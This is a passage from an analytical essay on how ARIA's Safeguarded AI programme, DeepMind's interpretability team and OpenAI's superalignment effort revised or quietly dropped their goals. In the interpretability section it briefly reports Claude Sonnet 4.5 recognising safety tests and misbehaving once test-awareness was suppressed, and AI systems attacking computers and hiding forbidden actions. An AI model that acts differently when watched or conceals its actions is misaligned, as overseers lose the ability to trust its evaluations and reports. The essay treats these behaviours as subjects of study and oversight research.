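| Method | Tools, one large machine-learning organisation, and applications mainly in physical systems | More tools, and applications that start with cybersecurity |

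Every row has changed, though some of the original plan survives. The tools were always part of it, and Dalrymple had listed greater resilience among the benefits he expected. Ammann still hopes to reach power grids and medical devices as the tools mature. The target value of a suitable domain only appears to have been cut, from Dalrymple's headline figure of billions of pounds to Ammann's hundreds of millions a year. Dalrymple also used the yearly figure in his criteria for choosing applications, and hundreds of millions a year soon add up to billions.

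The success criterion has become looser. Ammann expects users to compare the results with existing baselines, but she no longer requires an improvement in both performance and robustness. Because nobody knows how quickly AI will improve, she plans to keep "regularly recalibrating what counts as the new ambitious frontier". This is sensible for a funder whose forecasts have just been overtaken, but it leaves outsiders with no fixed result to judge the programme against when it ends in late 2027.

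Moving the £18 million looks mostly like an evolution of the plan, because ARIA gave a reason, supported it with evidence and kept working on tools that a gatekeeper would need. Giving up on a timely consensus looks like a retreat. Consensus was the step that connected the demonstration to a safer world, and ARIA dropped it because it no longer expected to reach one in time. ARIA declared this retreat but explained it poorly. Ammann gives the reason in one sentence and refers readers to the November interview for a discussion of both changes, but the interview covers only the pace of AI progress.

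Both reasons also come from outside the programme, so neither is evidence for or against Dalrymple's technical idea. The cancelled area was meant to test whether a controller with proven safety limits could outperform one without them. ARIA has not reported that this failed, and it cancelled the area before funding the organisation that would have attempted it.

### What stayed the same, according to ARIA

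ARIA introduced the November 2025 interview by saying that its conviction in the programme's vision "remains unchanged" and that only the path had changed. That was reasonable if the vision was a world in which mathematical proof makes AI trustworthy. But if ARIA meant the vision in the 2024 thesis, where countries agree to put powerful AI behind gatekeepers, the claim stopped being true after about six months. Someone who read the interview but not the second thesis would have a badly outdated idea of how far the programme had moved.

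ARIA made a similar claim when it announced the change of director in 2026, writing that the "core mission" was still to build a mathematical assurance toolkit for AI. In 2024, Dalrymple had stated the programme's goal as demonstrating that a gatekeeper could work, with the toolkit as one of three areas that would contribute to this. ARIA could describe the mission as unchanged because it now defined the mission as the part of the programme it had kept.

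Dalrymple's own views were changing in the same period. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, in January 2026 he cut his estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent, even if alignment research made no further progress. According to the notes to The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *Alignment with Awakening*, he has since turned from formal verification to an approach he calls "Alignment with Awakening", which he announced in April. He remains the programme's technical adviser. An organisation's statement of continuity is therefore not a reliable guide to what its researchers will believe a few months later. But his changes of view do not show that ARIA's claim about its conviction was false in November, because a person can think extinction unlikely and still want mathematical guarantees.

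### Two meanings of "Technical Area 2"

After cancelling the machine-learning area, ARIA gave its number, Technical Area 2, to Applications, which had been Technical Area 3. In an appendix headed "Context on Naming change", Ammann gives the old and new numbering and states that ARIA cancelled the original area.

In 2025 Technical Area 2 was a single £18 million award for machine learning. By November 2026 ARIA was spending £22 million on eight projects in Technical Area 2, ranging from the containment of AI agents to the security of code on millions of Android devices. The original area received no main award, and the £22 million pays for different work. Without the appendix, someone comparing the two figures could conclude that ARIA had expanded the area by £4 million and split the money among more teams.

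ARIA has labelled its old calls for proposals fairly well. In December 2026, its *Safeguarded AI* funding page had a note on the machine-learning call that the area "has been cancelled as part of a strategic pivot", and a note on the old applications call about its new scope. The page also invited further cybersecurity proposals on a rolling basis. Funded teams would work in eight-week sprints, and a separate team would attack the systems they built.

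In September 2026 ARIA's *Funded projects* page used the new numbering, but its description of the theory work was still based on the original plan, in which other technical areas would later produce the proof certificates. ARIA also still listed energy grids, supply chains and clinical trials as examples of where it might demonstrate the tools, although it had cancelled the call for further projects of that kind. This is probably old text that nobody has revised, but a visitor could take it for the current plan.

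The programme's parent category has also changed. Ammann's thesis places the programme in a group of ARIA projects called "Mathematics for Safe AI". By November the web address for that group led to ARIA's *Trust Everything, Everywhere*, with no explanation beside the new name. The programme kept its own name, budget and May 2026 thesis, so this looks like only a relabelling. It was still a quiet change, whereas ARIA had explained the renumbering of its technical areas in an appendix six months earlier.

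## Was the turn to "pragmatic" interpretability a retreat?

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out the computations inside a trained neural network. Its most ambitious aim was to reverse-engineer networks completely or almost completely. In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had given up that aim in favour of "pragmatic interpretability". The team changed course partly because of its own experiments, which it had published, whereas MIRI had announced a failure without showing the research behind it and ARIA had changed course mainly because of outside events.

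### Reading a network like a program

Developers train a neural network by adjusting billions of numbers until it gives good answers, rather than by designing its inner workings. They can look up any of these numbers but mostly don't know what they mean. Chris Olah was one of the first to try to find out systematically, starting at Google and later at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

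Until about 2020 the researchers studied image models. They found single neurons that responded to recognisable things, and could sometimes see how one neuron depended on another. A neuron that detected cars, for instance, relied partly on wheel detectors responding just below the car. If every neuron were like this, a patient researcher could in principle understand the whole network.

Language models turned out to be harder to interpret because most of their neurons responded to many unrelated words and ideas. Olah and his colleagues attributed this to superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) described the group's work at the time as laying a foundation, with superposition as the first obstacle. The group's larger hopes depended on overcoming it.

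*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes the larger hope as reading a network the way people read a computer program, so that the description of each part holds in every context. The safety argument followed from this hope, and Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's team, summed it up in the 2025 talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* as fully reverse-engineering a model "so we can say for sure there's no deception there".

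Researchers had not agreed on how much of a network they would have to explain, or how accurately, before they could call it reverse-engineered.

### Why sparse autoencoders looked promising

As a language model reads a text, each of its layers produces a list of several thousand numbers for every word or part of a word. Call one such list x. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that learns to rewrite x as a sum of a few entries from a very long dictionary:

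x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a fixed pattern of activity that researchers hope stands for one concept, and each f measures how strongly that concept is present. The constant b is the same for every text. The dictionary may have more than 100,000 entries, but for any particular x almost all the f's are zero. In one common version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (the number of f's that are not zero),

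where x̂ is the rewritten version of x. The first term measures how much the rewriting gets wrong and the second how many entries it uses. Raising λ gives shorter descriptions that are less accurate.

SAEs seemed to be what the ambitious aim needed. If they could undo superposition, researchers could list the concepts active at each step and then trace how one led to another. Anthropic found more than 30 million of these concepts, or "features", in one commercial model. It also traced some short chains of reasoning. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model activated a feature for Texas and then one for Austin. But Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts.

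Nobody had a list of a model's true concepts to check the dictionary against. Anthropic researchers writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread (2024) acknowledged that they had no gold-standard way to judge an SAE. In practice, researchers aimed for more accurate reconstructions from fewer features and scored SAEs on that trade-off.

Those scores could overstate how well SAEs worked. Suppose a model's prediction error is 2.0, rises to 12.0 when researchers replace a layer's activity with zeros, and is 2.5 when they replace it with the SAE's reconstruction. The SAE has "recovered" 95 per cent of the loss, but a model with an error of 2.5 may be far weaker than the original. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs usually made a model perform as if trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the computing power. Leo Gao, an OpenAI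 researcher, basically agreed. Nanda replied that nobody knew how to evaluate SAEs, though he still guessed that they could be useful.

### DeepMind tries a practical test

The DeepMind team's two main goals in 2024 were to scale SAEs to larger models and to study their basic science. The team then asked whether SAEs could do anything useful that simpler tools couldn't. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published the answer for one task, detecting when a user wants a chatbot to help with something harmful.

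The researchers trained detectors on 4,046 prompts, using the internal activity of Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models. Some of the harmful requests came with jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to comply anyway. Other prompts contained the same alarming text but had a harmless purpose, such as counting the words. The researchers then tested the detectors on 3,850 prompts from different collections, with jailbreaks and harmless rewordings that were not in the training data.

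The baseline was a linear probe, much like those of the fictional lie-detection group. It multiplies each number in x by a weight and adds up the results. The SAE detectors could use only a few features. Smith and colleagues expected this limit to help on unfamiliar prompts, because a detector built from a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training examples.

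They found the opposite. They scored each detector by the chance that it would rank a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A detector with a single SAE feature could not fit the training examples properly. With about 20 features, it did very well on familiar prompts but clearly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

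Another test showed that the SAEs were losing information. On familiar test prompts, a linear probe trained on x̂, the SAE's reconstruction of the activity x, scored only about 0.002 lower than one trained on x. On unfamiliar prompts, it scored 0.048 lower with the original SAEs and 0.039 lower with the ones trained further on chat.

SAEs did help the team find a flaw in the data. Among the features that best separated the two kinds of prompt, the team noticed one that responded to question marks. Only the harmless examples contained questions, so a detector could have scored well without learning anything about harm. The team fixed the data before running the comparison. This probably helped the linear probe too, which makes the comparison slightly unfair to SAEs. But Kantamneni and Engels (2025) found that simpler methods could also expose such flaws.

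One task on one model is limited evidence, and Smith and colleagues did not think their result justified a change of direction by itself. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would have done poorly. They were more worried by the pattern of results across several groups. Kantamneni and Engels had tested SAE detectors with scarce data, imbalanced data, wrong labels and unfamiliar examples, and found no consistent advantage over simple baselines. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they described these results as substantially more negative than their earlier ones.

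DeepMind's team therefore gave basic SAE research a lower priority, but kept SAEs as a tool and did not rule out returning to the research. Later work made the old scores look worse. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of four leading SAE designs accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data but found only 7–9 per cent of the features.

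Simpler tools such as linear probes can mislead too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. It points out that both SAEs and probes can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. So even if a linear probe is a better detector than an SAE, it doesn't necessarily explain the network better.

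### The announcement of December 2025

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published on 1 December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced that their team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering over the past year. The team would now work directly on problems that mattered for making advanced AI go well, choosing those its members were best placed to solve.

Their main example came from Anthropic. In safety tests before its release, Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared never to misbehave, because it had become much better at recognising tests. Researchers compared its internal activity on prompts that looked like tests and on prompts that looked like real use, then subtracted the difference. The model then misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time. The method needed almost no understanding of the rest of the network, and SAEs did no better.

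The team would measure its progress on proxy tasks, practical tests that stand in for the real goal. Success on a good proxy task would convince the researchers that they had made progress on the goal itself. Reconstruction scores had not met this standard. The error was falling, but nobody knew how low it had to go, and looking back on the first half of 2024, Nanda and colleagues felt they had learned little about whether SAEs could make a model readable.

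Proxy tasks can also mislead. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when it openly thinks "I should lie now". Such a detector could get a perfect score and still miss a model that was deceiving people strategically. They recommend checking regularly whether a proxy still tracks the goal, and replacing it when it doesn't. They also suggest a stopping rule for exploratory work, in which researchers set a time limit in advance, often two weeks, then look for a task on which their findings make a difference. If they can't find one, they may extend the limit once.

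In one section of the post, Nanda and colleagues say that the new programme is no longer mechanistic interpretability. It covers any work that uses a model's internals or tries to understand the model, including reading the reasoning a model writes out, which requires no access to the internals. They didn't much mind whether the team kept its old name, but someone who judged the work by that name alone could easily miss how much it had changed.

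### What the team gave up

Nanda and colleagues also ask in the post whether the team is just giving up, and their answer begins with "Maybe?" They accept that, strictly speaking, they are proposing to "give up on the ambitious goal of complete reverse-engineering". They add that they feel great about their actual goal, which is for advanced AI to go well.

Almost any safety project could claim to serve that wider goal, so it is a poor test of whether this agenda survived. The agenda aimed for near-complete reverse-engineering, and the team dropped that aim largely because it still looked far out of reach. The change was partly a retreat, which the team openly declared. But Nanda and colleagues also argue that better models had created problems worth studying that did not exist a year earlier. Some of the new work would have made sense even if SAEs had succeeded.

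The experiments behind the retreat show that SAEs were a disappointing tool for several practical tasks, but not that every method of reverse-engineering a network would fail. Nanda and colleagues offer some broader evidence, such as larger SAEs continuing to find concepts that smaller ones missed. They suspect that networks combine some readable structure with a long tail of messy rules of thumb, on which researchers have made little progress. But they can't rule out that the ambitious aim would work with more time, and they don't want everyone to stop trying.

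The biggest loss is in the theory of change. A complete account of a model could have shown that it contained no deception, but a partial account can't, because the deception might be in the unexplained part. In a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Nanda said that finding deceptive AI with medium reliability would still be incredibly helpful, as one safeguard among several. The fictional group made the same change when it settled for "useful signals".

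The team announced the turn in stages. In March it reported its doubts about SAEs and listed the directions it meant to explore instead. By the July interview, in Wiblin's summary, Nanda thought the most ambitious vision was "probably dead". The team gave its full explanation in December. Someone who read only the team's papers might have been confused for some months, but the delay was short and the final account was unusually frank.

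### Three objections to the pivot

Dan Hendrycks, who had doubted mechanistic interpretability for years, thanked Nanda for the post. "Most people pivot quietly," he wrote, though he gave no numbers or examples. He called the outcome "entirely foreseeable" and blamed a culture in which people deferred too much to admired researchers.

Hendrycks recorded his doubts early, leaving interpretability out of a 2021 list of unsolved problems in machine-learning safety because of them. The DeepMind team's account partly supports him, since the team concedes that practical tests would have sped up its SAE research considerably. But when an approach fails, that doesn't show that the many people who backed it should have known better. Someone who bets against an ambitious research programme will often be right, even if the programme was worth trying.

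Other critics thought the team was giving up too soon. Richard Ngo worried that the next generation might forget what the field had hoped to achieve. Gao defended the ambitious aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, also posted in December 2025. He compared full understanding to using a debugger on a faulty program instead of printing a few values and guessing. He also argued that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to predict when it will fail, which will matter if future AI is very different from today's.

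Gao thought the field could measure its progress towards this. Researchers can replace a feature's real activity with what their explanation predicts and see whether the model still works. Or they can remove everything outside the circuit that supposedly produces a behaviour and see whether the behaviour remains. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest versions of these tests, so researchers use weaker versions and try to work up to the stricter ones.

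Gao reported some progress. In 2022 researchers had explained one simple language behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between words. Each head had 64 channels, so the circuit had over 1,500. Gao's group could explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, but in models it had trained to be easy to read, whereas the 2022 circuit came from an ordinary model. Gao hoped the approach might lead to a readable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018.

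One reader questioned what "full understanding" could mean, since no person can hold every detail of a large model in mind. Even answering a single question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the network. If Gao settled for answers that were much more reliable than those from other methods, the reader saw no reason to call the work "ambitious" rather than "pragmatic". The reader liked most of the research and wanted it to continue, but objected to promising something that is probably impossible. Such promises also give an agenda an aim that no one can show it has missed.

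Another reader made what may be the best case for the ambitious work. If developers train a model until a deception detector stops going off, they may end up with a model that deceives in ways the detector misses. People who understood where the deception came from might be able to remove the cause. Whether this justifies more reverse-engineering depends mostly on whether that work can succeed before developers build dangerous systems, and the two sides disagree about that.

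In 2026 a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum raised a different objection to the pragmatic programme. Interpretability research can teach people how a model works, or it can improve a result they care about, and a project may do one without the other. Working with a model's internals takes a lot of resources. The critic argued that if researchers must also beat less demanding methods that ignore the internals, only projects that improve a score will survive, and understanding will gradually stop counting as success.

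The DeepMind team had anticipated some of this. A proxy task can test understanding directly, for example by asking researchers to discover a goal that someone has secretly trained into a model. The team also accepts predictions as tests, so researchers who think they know how a model does something should be able to say in advance what will happen when they interfere with it. This answers the claim that usefulness must replace understanding, but usefulness may still replace it in practice. Finding out would require tracking which projects a pragmatic team continues and which it drops.

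### Anthropic's target for 2027

In April 2025, a month after DeepMind's negative results, Amodei was much more optimistic. He wrote that Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also bet strongly that within 5 to 10 years it would become an "MRI for AI", a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI.

The first statement is a company goal with a near deadline, and the second is a forecast for the field. They are easy to confuse, so if Anthropic missed its goal, its supporters could point to the forecast and say that things were still on schedule.

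The 2027 goal is also hard to check. Amodei did not say which problems would count, how many a tool could miss, or how often it could raise a false alarm. The deadline is unclear too, because "by 2027" could mean the start or the end of the year.

By mid-2026, Anthropic's interpretability page had a section called "An evolving approach". It described the team's early work as mapping the internal mechanisms of models, and its current work as increasingly applying its methods to real models. A reader could take this change for the natural next step after a successful first phase.

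Lindsey (2026) gave a clearer statement on 3 December 2026 in *Interpretability team priorities update*. He wrote that the team had historically focused on a long-term agenda of "fully understanding the mechanisms" of neural networks. He said its priorities had shifted substantially over the past year towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team was also studying how models think at other levels of detail.

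Lindsey gives several reasons for the change. Newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so overseers who read only the written reasoning may miss more. AI systems have also attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and Anthropic needs to find out why. These are good reasons to change priorities, but they concern new needs, not failures of the earlier work, and they don't show whether the team still expects full understanding to be possible. So Anthropic has said it changed course, but has been less explicit than DeepMind about giving anything up.

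Lindsey's summary of the old and new priorities does not mention the 2027 target. The new priorities may suit that target better, since detecting most problems doesn't require a full account of the network. But the team is still researching how to monitor models for misbehaviour that they don't put into words, and much of its recent effort has gone into explaining incidents after they happened. Neither reliably finds most problems beforehand. In early December 2026, the target is best described as unproven, with between a few weeks and about a year left.

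Anthropic has been clearer about other safety goals. In a public log, it recorded that it had finished a goal on internal attack testing before the deadline of 1 January 2027. It also explained that it had renamed a project from "provable inference" to "inference verification" because the old name suggested too narrow a way of reaching the original aim, which was high confidence that nobody had tampered with a model's output. If Anthropic added a similar entry for the interpretability target, outsiders would know what it now means by that target.

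### Did everyone else follow?

Most of the field had not moved to pragmatic work by the end of 2025. In the yearly review of alignment research, the entry on *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) estimated that 30 to 60 people worked full time on this approach, while the entry on *Reverse engineering* estimated 100 to 200. The boundary is blurred, since the reviewers listed Amodei under the pragmatic heading even though he called for an MRI for AI that year. Still, the figures don't suggest that ambitious research had quietly disappeared.

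Work on reverse-engineering neural networks continued in 2026, even at Anthropic. In August, Turner and colleagues published a study of a one-layer language model, trying to separate its useful connections from those that are side effects of superposition. Their stated hope was still to read a network like a program.

Some researchers have become more optimistic. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that the field had misread its early evidence for superposition. The last layer of one early image model had seemed almost unreadable. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, 99–100 per cent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He believes that people can now understand most neurons in even the largest language models. If he is right, SAEs were built to solve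 a problem that was never severe, and their failure is only weak evidence against the original aim. He presents this as a working hypothesis, though, and knowing what each neuron responds to doesn't fully explain how billions of connections produce an answer.

Neuron research is also moving towards practical tests. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used single neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They were about as good as trained methods at steering a model's behaviour.

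Hendrycks may be right that most people pivot quietly, but the two large teams that changed course, at DeepMind and Anthropic, both announced it roughly a year after they began. A quiet retreat would be easier to miss among the 100 to 200 people still listed under reverse engineering. A group could stop expecting to explain a whole network but keep publishing circuits for small tasks, and its papers would look much the same. Gao pointed to part of this danger when he complained that researchers have little incentive to use stricter tests, because those tests make results look less impressive.

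## What became of OpenAI's four-year superalignment goal?

In July 2023, OpenAI gave itself four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It set up a team called Superalignment to lead the work, and disbanded it after about ten months. Journalists covered the team's end at length, but it is much less clear what OpenAI now intends to do by the original deadline of July 2027, which is still seven months away.

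### The promise of July 2023

In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike wrote that the goal was to "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years". They focused on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human level, rather than AI that matched people, because nobody knew how fast the technology would develop and they preferred to aim for the harder target.

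Developers train chatbots largely by having people rate the answers. This stops working once people can't tell a good answer from a bad one, so Sutskever and Leike expected the existing methods to fail on superintelligent systems. They did not plan to find all the new methods themselves. They wanted to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then use vast amounts of computing power to have it do much of the remaining work. To make sure that they could trust the first such system, they would:

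1. train it with help from other AI systems that assist people in judging its work, and study how the training carries over to tasks that nobody can judge;
2. search automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in its internal workings;
3. train some models to be misaligned on purpose, and check that these methods catch them.

OpenAI stated in a footnote that solving the problem would include producing evidence and arguments that convince the machine-learning and safety community that it had been solved. OpenAI named no judges and no threshold, so a critic couldn't test whether it had met this criterion, but the criterion did mean that the company couldn't simply declare the problem solved. If the researchers fell short of very high confidence, they hoped that their findings would at least help others to plan.

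OpenAI also promised 20 per cent of the computing power it had "secured to date", to be used over the next four years. This was a fixed total based on what it had secured by July 2023, and it excluded any computing power bought later. OpenAI did not say how it would spread the total over the four years.

Sutskever and Leike warned that their research priorities would change substantially as they learned more, so changing methods would have been consistent with the promise. Outsiders could hold OpenAI only to the aim and the date.

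### Weak models teaching strong ones

The superalignment team's main technical result came from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023). There were no superhuman models to supervise in 2023, so in the paper's experiments a small language model stood in for the human supervisor and a much larger one for the superhuman model.

The researchers first trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, some of them wrongly. Then they trained the large model on those labels. Finally they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do with a perfect teacher. They scored the result as the "performance gap recovered":

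PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

Suppose the small model gets 60 per cent of answers right, and the large model gets 90 per cent after training on correct answers but 75 per cent after training on the small model's labels. The large model has then recovered half of the gap, which is a PGR of 0.5. A PGR of 0 would mean that it did no better than the small model.

A student model can outperform its teacher because it may already have learned to do the task in earlier training. The teacher's labels then only have to indicate which task people want done. But the student may learn to copy the teacher's mistakes instead.

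Burns and colleagues tried this on 22 language datasets, on chess puzzles, and on the data OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward model, which predicts the answers people will prefer. On the language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its teacher was only as good as GPT-2, a model from 2019. When the researchers changed the training to encourage confident predictions, GPT-4 recovered nearly 80 per cent of it and performed about as well as GPT-3.5.

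Recovery was particularly poor for the reward model, the task closest of the three to the way developers train chatbots. Burns and colleagues concluded that training on human ratings would probably scale badly to superhuman models without further work. None of their improvements helped consistently in every setting, and they described the techniques as proofs of concept, not methods to deploy.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* also explains why its analogy might be too optimistic. The large models had been trained on a great deal of text by people who could do these tasks well, which made the right answers easy to elicit. A superhuman model will have few superhuman examples to learn from. It will also have been trained on countless examples of how people think, so it may imitate a human supervisor's errors more easily than GPT-4 imitated a small model's.

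Other researchers took up the idea. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), one of the theoretical papers that followed, traces the main limits to the quality of the teacher and the choice of training objective. It also warns against training the student for too long, since the student will start to fit the teacher's mistakes. By the end of 2024, the yearly review had a separate entry for weak-to-strong generalization, with an estimated 10 to 50 people working on it at several organisations.

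### The team loses its leaders

Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in mid-May 2024. The company then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), a Fortune investigation, quotes Leike's public reasons for leaving. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He also wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", but he did not say that the research had reached a dead end.

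Six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to the promised 20 per cent. It got far less in the quarterly budget, and managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips. One of the six said nobody had ever told the team whether the promise meant 5 per cent a year for four years, or 1 or 2 per cent at first and most of it at the end. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

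The sources disagreed about when the team's computing shortage began. Five said that it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the one member with enough influence to win arguments over computing. If they are right, a boardroom fight harmed the team. The sixth source said that the shortage had existed from the start, which would mean that OpenAI had never properly backed its own promise. Neither explanation depends on whether the research was working.

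Saunders (2024), who had resigned from OpenAI, gave the US Senate a similar explanation that September. He testified that the team's leaders and many key researchers had left "after struggling to get the resources they needed to be successful".

OpenAI defended the change by saying it had moved the researchers into its wider research organisation so that they would no longer work in isolation. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, took this argument seriously but accepted that critics had good reason to be sceptical. People who work beside the developers of a new model may find problems earlier than a separate team would. But researchers scattered across a company have no leader to request computing power for them, and nobody whose job is to meet the 2027 deadline.

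Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike on social media, thanking him and calling for a "very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing. Kahn interpreted this as a shift towards testing models under development and away from working out how to make much more powerful ones safe. That would be a change of aim as well as organisation, but the parts of the reply he quotes don't mention the four-year goal.

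### What the 20 per cent was for

In a July 2024 letter that Senator Schatz's office published, a group of US senators asked OpenAI what it was doing to dedicate 20 per cent of "its computing resources" to "research on AI safety". This wording was already looser than the original promise, which covered only the computing power secured by July 2023 and only superintelligence alignment.

OpenAI replied that it would keep its promise. In a 1 August post reproduced by NDTV, Altman wrote that, "as we said last july", the company would allocate at least 20 per cent to "safety efforts across the entire company".

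Altman was partly right. In its 2023 announcement, OpenAI had called the Superalignment team its main bet in basic research but had also said that many other teams would contribute, so the team had no exclusive claim to the 20 per cent. However, OpenAI had promised the 20 per cent for superintelligence alignment, and had described its work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT as separate and additional. By Altman's account, a filter that stops ChatGPT from giving out dangerous instructions could count towards the total.

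The new version is therefore much easier to satisfy, and Altman presented it as what OpenAI had said all along. Only someone who reads the original wording would notice the change. Nobody could show in 2024 that OpenAI had broken even the stricter original, because it had until July 2027 to spend the computing power and could in theory have saved most of the 20 units for the last year.

*Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, a summary of a 2026 New Yorker investigation, puts the team's actual compute allocation at 1 to 2 per cent, often on the company's oldest hardware. This fits what Kahn's sources told him and suggests how far OpenAI fell short of its promise, though the two percentages may not refer to the same total.

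### Following the aim instead of the team

The review itself gives this suggestion little support. Under Alignment Science, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* describes the use of reasoning models to prevent unsafe outputs and notes that the group's head, John Schulman, had left. This work is useful for current models, but it is a different project from building an automated researcher. The review's live entry for automated alignment research names Leike, who had already left the company, and lists one output for the year.

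The commenter and the reviewer were right that people elsewhere were still pursuing the agenda, but that work couldn't fulfill OpenAI's commitment, and it doesn't show what OpenAI was doing about its own goal.

A year later, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* listed several safety teams at OpenAI but "No named successor to Superalignment". Its entry under "Public alignment agenda" was "None", with a pointer to one researcher's personal views. The review also listed 13 pieces of OpenAI safety research, including studies of how to monitor a model's written reasoning. OpenAI was still doing alignment research, but the review found no public plan that connected it to the 2023 goal.

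OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team in early 2026. The 2024 review described that team's job as apparently some kind of company-wide oversight. Despite its similar name, the team was not the missing successor, and its closure is no evidence about what happened to automated alignment research.

By 2026 OpenAI was again talking urgently about automated research. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay by Sutskever's successor as chief scientist, gives the company's first priority as "building an automated AI researcher, iterating with it on the alignment problem", and keeping people involved as AI improves itself. This resembles the 2023 plan, but the essay mentions neither the Superalignment team nor the four-year deadline.

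The system has changed too. Sutskever and Leike wanted an automated alignment researcher to make superintelligence safe. Jakub Pachocki's automated AI researcher would also work on alignment, but OpenAI wants it to help the company stay at the frontier of AI development as well. A critical response on LessWrong, also called *An Alien Mind*, says that an automated alignment researcher needs technology very similar to what self-improving AI needs. If so, OpenAI can pursue both with much the same work, and outsiders will struggle to tell which is getting the computing power.

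OpenAI's 2023 plan was to build an automated researcher first and use it to solve alignment by July 2027. OpenAI now expects to have that researcher by March 2028, eight months after the deadline. Fortune (2026) quoted the company in September 2026 as making "strong progress" towards the March 2028 date, which the 2025 review had already listed in its table of lab leaders' timelines for fully automating AI research.

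OpenAI may expect a less capable system that can do only alignment research to arrive earlier, or it may now define an automated researcher more strictly than it did in 2023. It may also have given up on the date. Pachocki could have said which in one sentence, and he had an obvious place to do so.

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He added that OpenAI's main method of checking its models, which is to read their written reasoning, was becoming less reliable. OpenAI had promised to solve the alignment problem by a date then ten months away, but he did not mention that promise.

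A single essay isn't enough to show that OpenAI has never explained what happened to the deadline. But on the available record, OpenAI changed the goal quietly, even though the end of the team was public. It is uncertain whether the change was also a retreat, because OpenAI still wants to use automated researchers on alignment and has not said that it considers the original aim out of reach.

### An idea that nobody has tested properly

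None of this shows that automated alignment research doesn't work. The team lost its leaders and its chance of getting the promised resources less than a quarter of the way through its four years. It had not built the automated researcher, so it could not have found out whether one would solve the problem. The fictional lie-detection group would have been in a similar position if it had run out of money while its probes were still improving.

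People who have since studied automating alignment research disagree more about how likely it is to go wrong than about whether it is worth trying. *Can we safely automate alignment research*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that there is "a real shot" at doing it safely, but that it could plausibly fail at several points. It proposes automating the more empirical research first, then using the results to help automate conceptual work, which is harder to check.

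Some of the best evidence now comes from Anthropic, where Leike went to work. According to Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), the company first had its model Claude look for better ways to use weak models to teach stronger ones, the problem that Burns and colleagues had posed in 2023.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner then gave Claude ten known faults to fix, such as deception and excessive flattery. Jan Hendrik Kirchner had worked on OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments. For each fault, Claude searched the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a target model for about half an hour and used the scores to improve it. The best methods significantly reduced all ten faults and also worked on larger models. Twenty-eight experienced researchers, with up to eight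 hours each, did worse on the same benchmarks, and giving Claude their ideas as a starting point did not improve its results.

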